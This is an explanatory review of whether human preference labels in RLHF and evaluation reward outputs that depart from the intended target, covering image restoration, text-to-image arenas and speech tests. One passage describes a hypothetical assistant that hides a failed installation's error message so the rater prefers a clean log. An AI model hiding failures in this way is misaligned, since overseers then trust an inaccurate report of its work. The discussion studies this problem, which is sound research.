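# Do human preference labels reward outputs that depart from the intended target?

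## What does a preference label record, and when is a departure an error?

Generative models are computer programs that produce images, speech or text. Developers train them on large collections of examples, then often tune them further on human choices. A person compares two outputs for the same input and says which is better. The developer uses many such choices to adjust the model so that it produces more outputs like the ones people chose. Developers and researchers also use these choices to rank finished models.

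Many tasks have a target that doesn't depend on what people like. A restored photograph should show what was in front of the camera, a translation should keep the meaning of its source, and an answer to a factual question should be true. People may still like an output that misses the target. They may find a restored face more attractive with smoother skin than the sitter had, or prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. If raters regularly choose such outputs, training on their choices makes the model worse at the task its developers built it for.

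In a paired comparison, a rater sees two outputs and says which is better on a stated question. A preference label records the rater's answer. The rating protocol consists of the question, the instructions, the material shown, the answer options and the choice of raters. The intended target is what the output is supposed to match or satisfy, while a reference is a concrete example that stands in for the target, such as one human translation or a studio recording. A departure is a difference between an output and the intended target. People mostly find departures by comparing outputs with a reference, but references have faults too, so a departure may be an error, an improvement on a flawed reference or a variation that the task permits.

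### From choices to scores

A single label holds very little: A over B. To get from many labels to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives every output a score r and sets

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB))).

Equal scores give an even chance. If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. We can also calculate the difference in scores from the win rate. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would predict the same choices, because the formula uses only the difference. Comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to an added constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise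 Comparison Data?*

A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce such scores, including scores for outputs that nobody has compared. In training, each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the formula does not imply that human values really are a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the generative model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

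Pukdee and colleagues work out what the fitted scores contain. For each pair of outputs in each context, there is a probability that raters choose one over the other. If some set of scores reproduces all those probabilities, fitting will recover it, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Sometimes no such set exists, because raters may mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fitting then produces the scores whose predictions are closest to the probabilities on average, with more weight on the pairs that the dataset compares more often.

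A reward model's scores are derived entirely from raters' choices. The formula has no term for the photograph, the source text or the truth, so where raters favor outputs that depart from the target, a well-fitted reward model gives those outputs higher scores. Testing the model on fresh labels from the same protocol will not expose the problem, because those labels have the same bias. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

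### The question, the material and the rater

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat labels the way survey researchers treat questionnaire answers. A label measures a preference well when raters agree on what they are judging, hold a stable view of it, and use an interface that does not distort that view. The authors expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to meet these conditions, but others do not. "Helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Some content also gives raters no reason to prefer one reply to another. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, for example, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) also view RLHF as a survey, and conclude that it needs much stronger transparency standards.

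The wording of the question can change people's answers, though perhaps not by much. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed three groups of nine people the same pairs of routes through a simple grid map. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another which path had better immediate outcomes, and the third which path reflected better decision-making. The question about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly but significantly towards that criterion, while the question about decision-making produced a smaller shift that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with about 40 people per group, displaying a computed figure for each route shifted choices significantly, whichever of the two figures the researchers used.

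What the rater can see also matters because the rater has to infer the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. In the model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from the visible part, then compares the average value of each output under that belief. In one example, an assistant fails to install some software and hides the error message. The rater sees a clean log, assumes the installation succeeded, and chooses that log over one that shows the error.

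An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Two summaries are identical except that one contains an extra detail, which is false. The rater cares a good deal about accuracy, valuing a true detail at +1 and a false one at −4. Without the source text, the detail looks 90% likely to be true, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 0.5 means that the false summary wins 62% of the time. With the source text, the rater finds that the detail is false, its value drops to −4, and the false summary wins less than 2% of the time, even though the rater cares just as much about accuracy in both cases. A target that the rater cannot see, and that the question does not mention, affects the label only through what the rater happens to know or notice.

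*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that human preference datasets seldom allow an answer of "neither", so raters who notice no difference usually have to choose anyway. Irrelevant cues can then determine their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a psychological experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Wu's own study asked 50 people to choose between chatbot replies. In 200 cases, it then showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked for their reasons. In 91% of these cases, the person did not object. The swapped reply appeared without the other one beside it, so some people may have forgotten which they chose, and the result does not show that the original choices were random. But a single label is clearly weak evidence of a settled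 preference, and it takes many labels to establish a leaning.

### Targets, references and departures

Intended targets differ in how easily a rater can check them. A rater can compare an output directly with an original signal, such as a photograph or a recorded voice, and a computer can measure the difference. To check an output against a source text, the rater has to read both, and for a translation has to know both languages. A prompt specifies only some features of the output, so very different outputs can fully satisfy it. Facts are the hardest to check because the evidence usually isn't on the rater's screen. The examples below are invented.

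| Intended target | An error | An improvement on a flawed reference | A permitted variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signal | A restored face has a differently shaped mouth | The output lacks a hiss that the microphone added | The file has a different format but sounds the same |
| Source text | A translation drops the word "not" | The output has the right date where the human translator slipped | A synonym, or another word order |
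| Prompt | Three cats where the prompt asks for two | The output follows an instruction that the sample answer missed | The colour of the cats, if the prompt leaves it open |
| The facts | A wrong year | The output is right and the answer key is out of date | More detail or less, all of it true |

A preference for departures shows that labels reward the wrong thing only when the departures are errors. Someone who prefers one accurate wording to another is making a choice that the task allows. Someone who prefers the output with the corrected date has judged well. The mistake in that case is treating the faulty reference as the target, and an automatic score for closeness to that reference would give the better translation a lower score. But a label that favours the output with the dropped "not" raises the score of a worse translation.

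With pictures, it is hard to say when a departure is an error. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) explains that fidelity to an original is the same as quality only if the original is perfect; otherwise, observers may notice a change and like the changed version better. In *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over half a million judgments of photographs that a generative program had reworked. In about 41% of the judgments, raters put the reworked version above its original. Those versions are improvements if the target is a pleasant picture, but if the target is the scene itself, sharper eyelashes are an improvement only if the person had such eyelashes, and a rater who was not there cannot tell. The raters' preferences cannot settle whether a departure is an error, because every preferred departure would then count as an improvement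 by definition, and nobody could ever find a preference for errors.

### Two questions about the same pairs

In a mixed pair, one output keeps to the target and the other departs from it. Suppose a researcher has 100 mixed pairs, a sound reference for each, and independent confirmation that every departure is an error. Raters see both outputs and the reference. They choose the departing output in 62 pairs when asked which output they prefer, and in 12 when asked which is closer to the reference.

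Counts like these vary by chance. The standard error of a share p from n independent pairs is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 5 percentage points for 62 in 100. If raters had no preference, a split this uneven would occur in about one such study in fifty. The 95% range runs from roughly 52 to 72, so the direction of the preference is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. The count of 12 in 100 has a standard error of about 3 points and is far below 50.

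Of the 62 pairs in which the departing output won on preference, it can also have won on closeness in at most 12. In at least 50 pairs, then, raters preferred the output that they themselves placed further from the reference, so they could see the departure. A reward model that reproduced the preference answers would score the departing outputs 0.49 above the faithful ones, while one trained on the closeness answers would score them 1.99 below.

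If raters prefer the departing output in 62 of the 100 pairs but judge it closer to the target in about 50, they like something about the departing outputs but cannot tell that they depart. The labels still reward departures, but asking a different question would help little, because these raters need better material, more time or more expertise. A closeness count of 70 would mean that raters mistake the departure for fidelity, as could happen when they take a smooth translation for an accurate one. About 50 on preference and 12 on closeness would mean that raters notice the departure but it doesn't affect their preference. If both counts are near 50, the study has found no effect, although with only 100 pairs it could easily miss a five-point lean.

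Preference labels can still be a problem when raters prefer the departure in fewer than 50 of 100 comparisons. At 35 in 100, raters choose the faithful output more often, and the reward model scores departures 0.62 lower than faithful outputs. But about a third of the labels still mark an error as the better output, and the penalty is much weaker than it should be for the task.

People who answer both questions about a pair may adjust the second answer to fit the first, so separate groups are safer, though asking the same people saves effort. In *Quality Evaluation of Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2022), a study of programs that repaint a photograph in the style of another picture, 45 people judged each pair they saw on how well the content was preserved, how closely the style was matched, and overall.

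### What it takes to show a systematic effect

In ordinary preference datasets, unlike in the example, both outputs often keep to the target or both miss it. Raters' choices in those pairs reveal little about how they weigh the target against other qualities. Mixed pairs, where only one output keeps to the target, do reveal this, but the share in which raters prefer the departure doesn't show how common mixed pairs are. If 5 pairs in 100 are mixed and raters prefer the departure in 62% of those, they choose it over an output that keeps to the target in only about 3 of the 100 pairs.

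Outputs that depart from the target tend to differ from faithful ones in other ways. An invented detail makes a summary longer, and a program that alters a face may also brighten it. To test whether the departure itself caused a labeller's choice, a researcher can add the departure to a copy of the faithful output and change nothing else, or can match the pairs for length, loudness or brightness. Randomising which output appears on the left keeps a labeller's preference for one side from systematically favouring either kind of output.

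The study must also establish, independently of the raters, which output departs from the target and whether the departure is an error. It can use a measurement against the original recording, a bilingual expert who has the source text, or a checked answer key. Finally, the result has to exceed chance, and whether it does depends on more than the number of labels. A hundred labels from five raters on ten pictures hold less information than a hundred labels from different people on different pictures, because one odd picture can shift all ten of its labels in the same direction. The 5-point sampling error in the example assumes independent pairs, so it would be too small for the study with five raters.

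### References shown, hidden and absent

In a test with a shown reference, the rater sees the target, or a stand-in for it, next to the outputs. *Fidelity-preserving Learning-Based Image Compression* (2024) describes a test that shows the original picture between two compressed versions. The rater chooses the version more similar to the original or presses a button for no preference. The paper argues that without the original on screen, the comparison would measure appeal instead of fidelity.

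A hidden reference is the original, placed among the outputs without a label so that raters judge it like any other sample. Chen and colleagues did this in effect by showing the original and reworked photographs side by side in random order. This is the most direct way to find out whether people prefer a departure to the original. It can also check the raters, since people who give a low score to a recording that is plainly better than the rest may not be listening. It cannot show whether raters who chose the altered version could have identified the original.

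Without a reference, the rater sees only the outputs and, usually, the prompt. Comparisons of chatbot replies typically work this way. Both replies come from a model and both may depart from the facts, but raters can check them only against their own knowledge unless the protocol asks for research.

In an earlier study, Men, Hosu and colleagues asked people which of two computer-generated video frames had better quality, without showing them the true frame. They worried that this introduced a bias, since true frames can themselves contain distortions. In *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020), they showed the true frame and asked which output was closer to it. They also enlarged the worst regions and exaggerated the differences, which helped raters see small faults. Because they changed the images as well as the question, a change in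 the ranking can't be attributed to the question alone.

A cleaner design has three groups of raters judge the same pairs. The first group says which output it prefers without seeing the reference, as in most training data. The second answers the same question but sees the reference. The third also sees the reference, but says which output is closer to it. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of seeing the reference, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the question.

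## Do viewers prefer pictures that depart from the original or the prompt?

In the 1990s, colour researchers studied how vivid a reproduction should be by asking people how good each photograph was and how natural it looked. In *Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes*, Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder (1993) changed the chroma of photographs (the strength of a colour, as distinct from its hue and lightness). Their results suggested that people generally prefer a picture that is more colourful than the original.

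Two years later, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995), in *Naturalness and image quality*, multiplied either the chroma or the hue angle of every pixel by a constant and had ten people rate the results. When the hues moved away from the original, the ratings for quality and naturalness fell together. When the chroma changed, the two ratings differed slightly but systematically, because people preferred pictures that were more colourful but somewhat unnatural. Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, cite the three researchers' 1997 study of chroma, along with four other papers, for the same finding that people preferred the more colourful picture although they realised it looked a little unnatural.

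Kuijsters and colleagues repeated the test on a 3D television, with flat versions of the pictures for comparison. In separate sessions, twenty people rated the quality and naturalness of two scenes at 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 times the original chroma. Quality peaked at 1.2 and naturalness at 1, the original level. At 1.8 both ratings had dropped. For the 3D pictures, chroma had a statistically significant effect on the gap between the two ratings, but it accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation. For the flat pictures, they found no significant effect.

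Several studies found this preference in the same direction, but the effect is small and so were the groups of viewers. A small gap on a rating scale could still matter in a paired comparison. If two versions of a photograph differ only in colour, a rater who has to choose can only judge by colour, and a slight preference for stronger colour could decide most of the labels.

It is less clear whether the extra colour is an error. The viewers had not seen the scenes, so they judged naturalness by what they remembered of skin, grass and sky in general. A camera may record less colour than was there, in which case the version at 1.2 could be closer to the scene than the file the researchers called the original. Kuijsters and colleagues favour another explanation, that stronger colour increases contrast and makes objects easier to tell apart. Earlier experiments that they review fit this account.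 Raising the brightness contrast of black-and-white pictures produced the same gap between quality and naturalness, but changing the hue or the colour temperature, which doesn't spread the colours further apart overall, produced none. This suggests that viewers like only some kinds of change. The amount of colour they prefer also varies between pictures. Kumakura, Schmid and colleagues (2019) found, on a display that can show unusually saturated colours, that whether people preferred the original or a more saturated version depended on how colourful the original was.

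### Why realistic restoration needs invented detail

Strengthening a photograph's colours doesn't change its content, but restoring a damaged photograph requires a program to supply content that the damage destroyed. Super-resolution, which turns a small picture into a larger and sharper one, also requires a program to supply missing content. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that such programs have a tradeoff between low distortion and high perceptual quality. Low distortion means that the output differs little from the original on average. They define high perceptual quality as looking like a natural picture, whether or not it resembles the original.

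A single pixel illustrates the conflict. Suppose the original pixel was black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the damaged photograph gives no information about which. A program that always outputs the average, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25 every time, and no program can achieve a lower average. But its output is grey, which the original pixel could not have been. A program that picks black or white at random produces pixels that look real, but it is wrong half the time, with a squared error of 1, so its average error is 0.5.

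Blau and Michaeli measure realism with an imaginary observer who sees either a real picture or a program's output, with equal probability, and guesses which it is. The observer knows how often each kind of picture occurs among the real pictures and among the program's outputs. The best possible success rate is ½ + ½ × d, where d measures how much the two collections differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Realism is perfect when the best possible success rate is 50%.

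| What the program outputs for the pixel | Average squared error | Observer's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.25 or 0.75, at random | 0.3125 | 100% |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0 or 1, at random | 0.5 | 50% |

Human raters would probably miss the fault in the program that always outputs white, because each output is a good pixel on its own. The observer detects the program only by knowing that white should appear half the time, and a rater who looks at one picture at a time can't tell that it appears too often. Blau and Michaeli produced the same fault with a set of handwritten digits and blank tiles, in which about one tile in eleven was blank. They added noise to the tiles and then restored them in two ways. Averaging over all the possible originals gave blurry digits. Choosing the most likely original gave sharp tiles, but more of them were restored as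 blank as the noise increased.

Blau and Michaeli show that no measure of error reliably favours pictures that are both accurate and realistic, so replacing the crude measures that people often blame for the conflict cannot be relied on to resolve it. When damage destroys information, minimising the average error cannot guarantee realistic outputs across different kinds of pictures and damage. Close to the limit of what is possible, a program can improve accuracy only by giving up some realism, and vice versa.

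For squared error, *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) works out the exact price of realism. In the notation of *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), the formula is

D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))².

Here P is the distance between the program's outputs, taken as a collection, and real pictures, and D(P) is the smallest error a program can have at that distance. D* is the smallest error any program can achieve, and P* is that program's distance. For the pixel, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5. Perfect realism means P = 0, so the error is 0.25 + 0.5² = 0.5, the same as for the random guess. Halfway, at P = 0.25, the error is 0.25 + 0.25² = 0.3125, as in the second row of the table. The square of P* cannot exceed D*, so perfect realism at most doubles the smallest possible error, as it does for the pixel.

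This mathematics doesn't involve people's preferences, but if raters choose the picture that looks real over the grey average, their labels favour the output with up to twice the error. Both outputs are wrong about the pixel, and which mistake is worse depends on the use. In a medical scan, a doctor can tell from a blurred patch that information is missing, but not from a sharp invented one. Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as a case where accuracy matters most.

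The tradeoff cannot explain why people might choose an altered picture over an intact original. The original has no error and is already a natural picture, so lost information cannot be the reason for that choice.

### Reworked photographs against their originals

Chen and colleagues tested that choice on a large scale with a dataset called DiffIQA. They took 2,840 pictures from existing collections, the internet and their own cameras, and cropped them into 29,868 squares. A generative program then reworked each square six times, producing 179,208 versions. To get a range from worse to better, the researchers varied the program's settings at random and sometimes damaged the square first. At least three of the 240 participants compared each version with its original, taking 3.4 seconds per comparison on average.

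The participants judged whether one picture had worse, similar or better "perceived quality" than the other. By majority vote, 42.5% of the versions counted as better than the original, 42.7% as worse and 13.8% as similar. The researchers discarded the remaining 1%, where the three votes were all different. Excluding ties, the reworked version won 49.9% of the time. DiffIQA therefore shows that a generative program can produce tens of thousands of altered pictures that people prefer to the original, but not that people generally prefer reworked photographs. The 42.5% also depends on the program and on how often the researchers damaged its input, so it isn't a fixed fact about viewers.

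Chen and colleagues regard the preferred versions as better pictures. They argue that many originals are of poor quality because lenses and sensors have limits, and that a program can improve on them. This is true of photographs with noise or blur. But the labels record only perceived quality, so they cannot be used to distinguish such repairs from invented detail.

PSNR is a standard score that rises as the squared difference from the original falls. In the part of the test data where the reworked picture is worse than its original, PSNR ranks pictures as people do 92.1% of the time. Where the reworked picture is better, the figure drops to 18.2%, although guessing would give 50%. So when viewers thought a program had improved on the original, they usually rated the picture further from it higher. Newer measures designed to imitate human vision had the same problem. LPIPS, which compares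 pictures using a neural network's internal features, matched viewers' rankings only 23.7% of the time in these cases.

To fix this, Chen and colleagues built a score called A-FINE, which is the sum of a term for fidelity to the original and a weighted term for how natural the output looks. Lower is better for both terms. The weight on naturalness is exp(k(N(original) − N(output))), where N is the naturalness term and k is a learned positive number. If k is 1 and the output's naturalness term is 1 point worse than the original's, the weight is 0.37 and fidelity counts for more. If the output's is 1 point better, the weight is 2.72. A-FINE agrees with viewers in 78.5% of the cases where the reworked picture is better and 82.3% of those where it is worse.

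A-FINE clearly predicts people's choices better than earlier measures, but using it as a training target would carry a risk. Its formula gives fidelity relatively less weight the more natural the output looks compared with the original. A convincing but invented face would benefit from this as much as a denoised photograph would.

The same researchers built a second test set, SRIQA-Bench, from 100 photographs. They shrank and damaged each one, then used ten super-resolution programs to rebuild it. Two were regression models, which aim to minimize error and tend to produce smooth pictures, and the other eight were generative. At least ten people judged every possible pair among the ten outputs and the original. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as otherwise identical to DiffIQA's, so viewers were again judging perceived quality.

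PSNR matched the human choice in 80.7% of pairs within the regression group, 41.7% within the generative group, and only 34.7% across the whole set. The overall figure is lower than the other two because it includes pairs that put a regression output against a generative one. We estimate that PSNR matched the human choice in only 10 to 20% of those mixed pairs, depending on how the originals are counted. People therefore chose the output with the larger pixel error in at least 80% of the mixed pairs, strongly favoring realism over pixel accuracy.

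A picture can have a large pixel error, however, without showing anything false. If a program draws every blade of grass correctly but one pixel too far to the left, the squared error can be large, and a blurred lawn can have a smaller one. The 80% therefore overstates how often people preferred a picture with something untrue in it, and the test has no separate count of those cases.

### When the damaged picture becomes the target

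If viewers often prefer a reworked picture to the original, a developer could train on the reworked one. Du Chen and Lei Zhang, who later worked on DiffIQA, published a method in 2023 for using human guidance to produce new "ground truth" pictures for super-resolution. If the chosen picture contains an invented detail, a program that reproduces the true scene will count as wrong.

Song, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *RefReward-SR*, instead compare each output with the small, damaged picture from which the program started. They criticize existing methods for three reasons. Scores that measure closeness to the original penalize plausible details that are slightly out of place. Scores that ignore the original can be high for sharp pictures with false textures, or even for a picture that has turned the subject into someone else. And real-world originals sometimes have faults, which a program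 that learns to match them will also reproduce.

Annotators for the RefSR-18K dataset saw a low-resolution picture and four larger candidates, drawn at random from the outputs of eight programs and the original. The original therefore appeared as a hidden reference in roughly four groups out of nine. The annotators ranked the candidates on two criteria, whether the details matched the structures and meaning of the low-resolution picture and whether the objects looked natural and free of distortion. They could declare ties, and at least three people ranked each group.

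This protocol is much closer to the task than a question about quality alone, since annotators can see part of the evidence and are told to use it. Song and colleagues rejected about half of the candidate annotators because their answers did not agree well enough with those of experts, and later removed groups of pictures on which the remaining annotators disagreed substantially. That left 4,699 groups with 18,796 pictures. This probably makes the labels cleaner, but they no longer show what ordinary viewers would choose.

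The low-resolution picture is a weak target because different originals can shrink to the same picture. If a block of four pixels, each black or white, is averaged into one pixel with a value of 0.5, two of the four were white. There are six ways to place two white pixels, and all six fit the small picture perfectly, though only one is the original. An annotator with the small picture can reject a block with three white pixels but cannot tell which of the six is correct. The method therefore catches restorations that contradict the low-resolution picture, but not those that add unsupported detail consistent with it. People may well accept any of the six versions in a holiday photograph, but in a number plate five of them are errors.

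Song and colleagues trained a reward model on the annotators' rankings and used it to tune a super-resolution program. The total reward also includes a general score for picture quality and a penalty, measured with LPIPS, for moving away from the original. The original is no longer the standard for the rankings, but the penalty still limits how far the program can depart from it.

### Pictures made from a prompt

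A text-to-image model's target is the prompt, since there is no original picture to match. Preference labels reward departures from the prompt only if people choose a prettier picture that leaves out or changes something the prompt asks for.

Public "arenas" collect such choices in large numbers. Users type a prompt, see pictures from competing models and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these rankings with a direct test of how well the models follow prompts. The test uses 310 difficult prompts from the arena's users, averaging about 430 words each. A language model splits each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, such as whether an object is present and whether it has the right colour. A second model that can read images then answers the questions for each picture. If an object is missing, every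 question about its colour or position counts as a "no".

The best of the 11 commercial systems satisfied 85.5% of the questions and the worst 52.3%. Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th in the arena but 10th out of 11 on the test, while Recraft V4 ranked 29th in the arena but 4th on the test. Ban and colleagues conclude that a high arena rank does not predict faithfulness to the prompt, and that voters sometimes put looks ahead of faithfulness.

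The paper's own table supports a weaker claim. Across the 11 systems, the rank correlation between arena score and faithfulness is about 0.65, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The system people liked best was also the most faithful, and the one they liked least was the least faithful. The two results also come from different prompts. People in the arena vote on everything users type, while the test uses only the hardest requests, and a model may follow ordinary prompts well but fail to follow a 430-word one. Some of the mismatch probably reflects voters who care more about looks, but the comparison cannot show how much.

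The answers are fairly reliable. The model that scored the systems agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a separate set of 1,810 questions. When a different language model wrote the questions for the 310 prompts, no system moved by more than one place in the ranking.

### Training on votes and training on the prompt

Ban and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests cause and effect much more directly. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on 10,000 arena prompts with one reward at a time. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes pictures like the above-average ones more likely.

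One of the rewards was HPSv3, a reward model trained on about a million human comparisons. After 1,000 training steps, the generator's HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, but its score on the yes/no questions had fallen by about 14%. Faithfulness fell even though HPSv3's labellers had considered both looks and faithfulness to the prompt. When the researchers used the yes/no questions as the reward instead, faithfulness rose by 8% and the preference scores did not improve.

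Faithfulness fell less on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev. Training it with PickScore, a reward model built from about 500,000 human choices, lowered faithfulness by only 1.1%. Training it on the yes/no questions instead raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered the PickScore by 2.5%. The two generators and the two reward models differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap between 1.1% and 14%, but preference tuning clearly does not reduce faithfulness by one typical amount.

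The two goals were also compatible. The researchers rewarded FLUX.1-dev for both PickScore and the yes/no questions, rescaling the two rewards within each group of pictures before adding them so that the one with the larger spread would not dominate. Faithfulness rose by 10.5%, more than when it was the only goal, and PickScore rose by 3.5%. Mixing several preference rewards did not have this effect. A generator that Ban and colleagues tuned on four of them at once won only 38.2% of comparisons with the untuned Stable Diffusion model. The judge was an AI model told to consider faithfulness as well as quality, which may have counted against the tuned generator.

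The researchers collected 1,899 human votes, about 300 for each of six comparisons, to see whether people agreed with that judge. In every pair, one picture came from the Stable Diffusion model they had tuned on both rewards.

| Opponent of the model tuned on both rewards | Share of human votes for the model tuned on both |
|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 55.9% |
| Tuned on PickScore | 56.2% |
| Tuned on HPSv3 | 63.0% |
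| Fine-tuned on its own best pictures | 64.9% |
| Tuned on four preference rewards | 70.2% |
| Tuned on ImageReward | 95.5% |

ImageReward is another reward model built from human rankings. The margins over the untuned generator and the PickScore model are barely larger than chance would produce with 300 votes, but the other margins are clearly larger.

These votes change how we should read the 14% loss. If people had simply wanted prettier pictures at the expense of the prompt, they should have preferred the HPSv3 model to the untuned generator. Nobody compared the two directly, but the table shows that the HPSv3 model lost to a common opponent 63.0% of the time and the untuned generator lost to it 55.9% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the HPSv3 model should therefore beat the untuned generator in about 43% of comparisons. Given the number of votes, the true figure could be 50%,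 but there is no sign that people liked the pictures more after the HPSv3 score had risen by a third. The same estimate for the model tuned on ImageReward is about 6%, so people firmly rejected its pictures.

At least part of the lost faithfulness therefore comes from training rather than from what viewers want, because reward models stop representing people's choices once a generator has trained hard against them. The votes also give no sign that people object to faithfulness, since the model trained on the prompt as well as PickScore did slightly better than the model trained on PickScore alone. But people voted for the picture they preferred overall, so the votes cannot show how much of any win came from following the prompt.

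Ban and colleagues measured the loss of prompt details but not saturation or gloss, so their results do not show whether preference tuning makes pictures more saturated and glossy. The colour studies suggest that it might, because if raters like slightly stronger colours than look natural, their labels will reward them. Ban and colleagues' claim that preference rewards favour "aesthetics" is an interpretation of the scores, and a developer's impression that tuned pictures look too shiny is even weaker evidence. A direct test would measure the chroma of pictures from the same prompts before and after tuning.

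Human choices were still useful for judging looks. When the researchers replaced PickScore with a second list of yes/no questions about the picture's attractiveness, the win rate fell by 1.7 points and computation rose about tenfold.

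## Do listeners prefer synthetic or restored speech to the human recording?

Text-to-speech and speech restoration programs have different targets. A text-to-speech program's target is to read a text aloud, sometimes in a particular person's voice. A recording of someone reading the same sentence is only a reference, so a program that pauses in different places or sounds more cheerful may still meet the target. A speech restoration program cleans up a noisy or damaged recording. Its target is what the speaker said, in the speaker's own voice, so a changed word is an error even if it sounds pleasant.

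### The three usual tests

In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, a listener hears one clip at a time and rates it, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Researchers average the ratings for each system. The listener has nothing to compare the clip with, so the test often fails to distinguish systems of similar quality.

In a comparison mean opinion score (CMOS) test, listeners hear two clips of the same sentence without being told where either came from. They rate one against the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for no difference. If they always rate the program's clip against the recording, an average above zero favours the program. The sign of each rating amounts to a preference label, and the average also reflects how strong the preferences were.

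In a MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor") test, the listener first plays a recording of a sentence, labelled as the reference. The listener then scores several unlabelled clips of the same sentence, all on the same page, from 0 to 100: one from each system, a hidden copy of the reference, and an anchor, which is a deliberately degraded clip that helps listeners calibrate the scale. Listeners can replay clips and change scores before moving on. Scores above 80 count as "excellent" and those from 60 to 80 as "good".

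The MUSHRA standard discards listeners who rate the hidden reference, an unlabeled copy of the original recording, below 90 in more than 15% of items. Engineers developed the test for codecs, which compress a recording and then rebuild it. A codec's target is the recording itself, so a listener who marks down the hidden copy has imagined a fault. With text-to-speech, a careful listener may mark the recording down because the reader sounded bored, so the rule can remove the listeners most likely to prefer synthetic speech.

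### The MANGO study

In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) trained three text-to-speech systems (FastSpeech2, VITS and StyleTTS2) on Hindi and Tamil recordings and used them to compare these tests. Their dataset, MANGO, contains 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers. Each person scored five clips of each of 100 sentences, in either the standard MUSHRA test or one of three variants. They also ran a CMOS test in which 15 listeners per language compared the systems' speech with the recordings.

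In Tamil, StyleTTS2 scored higher than the human recording in the blind comparison, with a CMOS of +0.24 ± 0.09. Listeners preferred StyleTTS2 in 54% of comparisons and the recording in 41%, and heard no difference in 5%. But in the standard MUSHRA test, StyleTTS2 scored 71.38 and the recording scored 85.22. In Hindi, the two best systems scored slightly below the recording in the blind comparison (−0.11 for StyleTTS2 and −0.10 for VITS) but more than 16 points below it in MUSHRA.

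Varadhan and colleagues argue that the labelled reference leads listeners to reward clips for resembling it, and so to penalize a good reading with a different rhythm or intonation. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told listeners to play the reference carefully "to understand high quality". In a survey of 89 participants after the test, 55% preferred one of two sample clips because it was closer to the reference.

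One variant removed the labelled reference but kept the hidden copy. Another kept the labelled reference but replaced the single overall judgment with a scoresheet, and the last used the scoresheet without a labelled reference. On the scoresheet, listeners rated liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100 and counted faults. The score was the average of the three ratings minus 25 points for each skipped word, 10 for each severe mispronunciation, and 5 for each mild mispronunciation, unnatural pause, digital artefact or sudden jump in energy. For example, ratings of 85, 90 and 95 average 90, and one skipped word and one mild mispronunciation reduce the score to 60.

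| Test | Tamil: StyleTTS2 | Tamil: recording | Hindi: VITS | Hindi: recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MUSHRA | 71.38 | 85.22 | 67.65 | 84.18 |
| No labelled reference | 76.64 | 78.69 | 68.75 | 76.39 |
| Scoresheet, labelled reference | 88.82 | 94.61 | 75.62 | 90.87 |
| Scoresheet, no labelled reference | 91.10 | 95.99 | 85.68 | 88.63 |

Removing the label cut the gap from 13.8 points to 2.1 in Tamil and from 16.5 to 7.6 in Hindi. In Hindi, VITS gained only 1.1 points while the recording lost 7.8, so the label had probably widened the gap mainly by helping listeners recognise the hidden copy and give it a high score. In Tamil, the gain and the loss were about equal.

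The scoresheet results fit the researchers' explanation better in Hindi, where removing the label raised VITS by 10 points and lowered the recording by only 2. But each scoresheet test had only 20 listeners per language, compared with about 100 in the other tests. The scoresheet roughly halved the spread of scores, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from listeners weighing qualities differently.

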